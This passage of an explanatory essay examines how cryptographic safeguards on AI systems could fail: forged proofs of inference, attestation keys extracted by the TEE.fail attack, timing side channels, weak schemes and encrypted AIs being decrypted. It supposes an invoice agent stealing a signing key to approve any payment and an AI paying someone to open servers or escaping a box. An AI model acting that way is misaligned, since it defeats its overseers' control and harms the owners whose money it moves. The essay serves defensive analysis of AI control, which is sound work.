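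A failure like this in provable inference would let a provider put his own account number in a payment order and attach a valid proof to it. The 2025 demonstration doesn't show that FlashProve or Sable is insecure, because it depended on the freedom to design the program, and they prove statements about models with a fixed structure. One repair is to use a hash function too complex for the program being proved to compute. That blocks the known method, but others might exist. The bank could also send its own random values during the proof, which removes the hash from this step but requires the bank to stay online. The commitment to the weights would still depend on a hash function, so a provider who found two models with the same fingerprint could switch between them.

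### Physical access to a chip

Attestation requires the signing key to stay inside the chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on Intel and AMD servers. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover attestation keys, then used the keys to forge attestations. They also showed that the attack could undermine the attestation of Nvidia GPUs used for AI.

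Someone who extracts such a key can sign a statement that the approved invoice program is running on protected hardware when a different program is running elsewhere, and the bank's check would pass. The manufacturer can revoke the key only after it learns of the theft.

Intel and AMD don't promise that their products prevent this kind of physical attack, and Wang and colleagues exclude hardware attacks from their proof. Excluding these attacks is more reasonable when the attacker is an AI than when it is the AI's owner, because software can't open a server by itself. A provider can open its own servers, and so can a government that wants to hide a training run from inspectors. An AI could also pay or persuade somebody to open one. Guards and tamper-resistant cases would make this harder, but the bank would then have to trust the guards.

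### Mistakes in code and leaked signals

An attacker may be able to exploit errors in the code that implements the cryptography, without breaking the mathematics or the hardware. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* said that attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even when it is bad, and target the implementation instead. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found implementation errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption.

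Correct code can still leak a secret through a side channel. Suppose a program checks an eight-digit code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. The reply takes slightly longer with each additional correct digit. An attacker who measures the delay can find the digits one by one in at most 80 attempts, whereas trying every code might take 100 million. Programmers can prevent this by making the program check all eight digits before it replies, but the processor may still leak information through its power use or its memory.

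The consequences depend on what leaks or fails. If the invoice agent obtained the director's signing key this way, it could approve any payment. A bug in a verifier could let a forged proof of inference through. Anyone who obtained the key to an encrypted box could copy the AI and run it outside.

### Machine-checked proofs

AI can also help with the defence, and machine-checked proofs of code, like those for Signal, can rule out many implementation errors and catch mistakes in the mathematics. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* relays a report on CryptanalysisBench, a test of how well AI models attack ciphers, which says that models found an error in the published security proof of a scheme called KINDI.

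Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct used Claude to translate about thirty pages of new arguments about a zero-knowledge system into Lean. The translation showed that one protocol had a slightly weaker privacy property than the paper claimed. Claude wrote most of the proofs without help, but people had to correct its definitions. Some of the cheating provers it defined were too weak because they couldn't remember everything a real one would know. Rabin's proof about signatures had a similar fault.

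Anthropic published Lean versions of its lattice proofs, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. A Lean proof that a signature is secure if factoring is hard would also remain correct if somebody found a fast way to factor, but it would no longer show that the signature is secure.

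### Larger keys and second locks

Larger keys provide a margin against better algorithms. If an attack halves the exponent, a 256-bit key still takes 2¹²⁸ steps to find. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support. But larger keys help little if an attack's running time is a low power of the key length. If an attack on an *n*-bit key takes *n*³ steps, doubling the key length makes it only eight times slower. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competition, had a weakness that let researchers break it in about an hour on a single ordinary computer.

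The bank could also require two signatures from schemes that rely on different problems, so that a forger would have to break both. If each scheme had a 5% chance of failing within ten years and the failures were independent, the chance that both failed would be 1 in 400. But one advance in AI could make both failures more likely, so the true chance is probably higher. Such hybrid systems are already common on the web. According to Martin, about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, typically paired with an older method.

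When a scheme fails, people need to replace it quickly. A bank can install new signature software, but MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency has warned that hardware anchoring a system's security may be impossible to update after purchase. Attestation chips are this kind of hardware.

An encrypted AI is even harder to protect. A forged signature harms the bank only if the bank still accepts that signature scheme, but anyone who has kept a copy of an encrypted AI can decrypt it once a better attack exists. Even if the custodians of its key destroy their pieces, the AI stays shut off only until someone breaks the encryption.

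### Post-quantum schemes

Post-quantum schemes replace factoring and related problems with problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve quickly. These schemes may be needed more urgently than it once seemed. Valsorda reports in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that Google has sharply reduced its estimate of the quantum resources needed to break 256-bit elliptic curves, which many current signatures use. But some of the replacement problems are newer, and Green thinks too few people have studied any of the problems behind public-key cryptography to rule out better attacks. He is more confident in symmetric ciphers, because their deliberately messy design gives an attacker less structure to exploit.

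Signatures don't need the extra structure. Lamport's one-time scheme uses only a one-way function, and in 2024 NIST standardised SLH-DSA, a signature scheme whose security rests on hash functions. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, but that hardly matters for a payment order. The signature check protecting the company's bank account could therefore remain secure even if an AI could break schemes based on factoring, elliptic curves and lattices.

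Nobody knows how to build homomorphic encryption from hash functions alone. Practical schemes rely on lattices, often structured ones. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for alternative foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup. One alternative for a box is to split the AI between three parties. No mathematical discovery could defeat this arrangement as long as no two of them pooled their shares.
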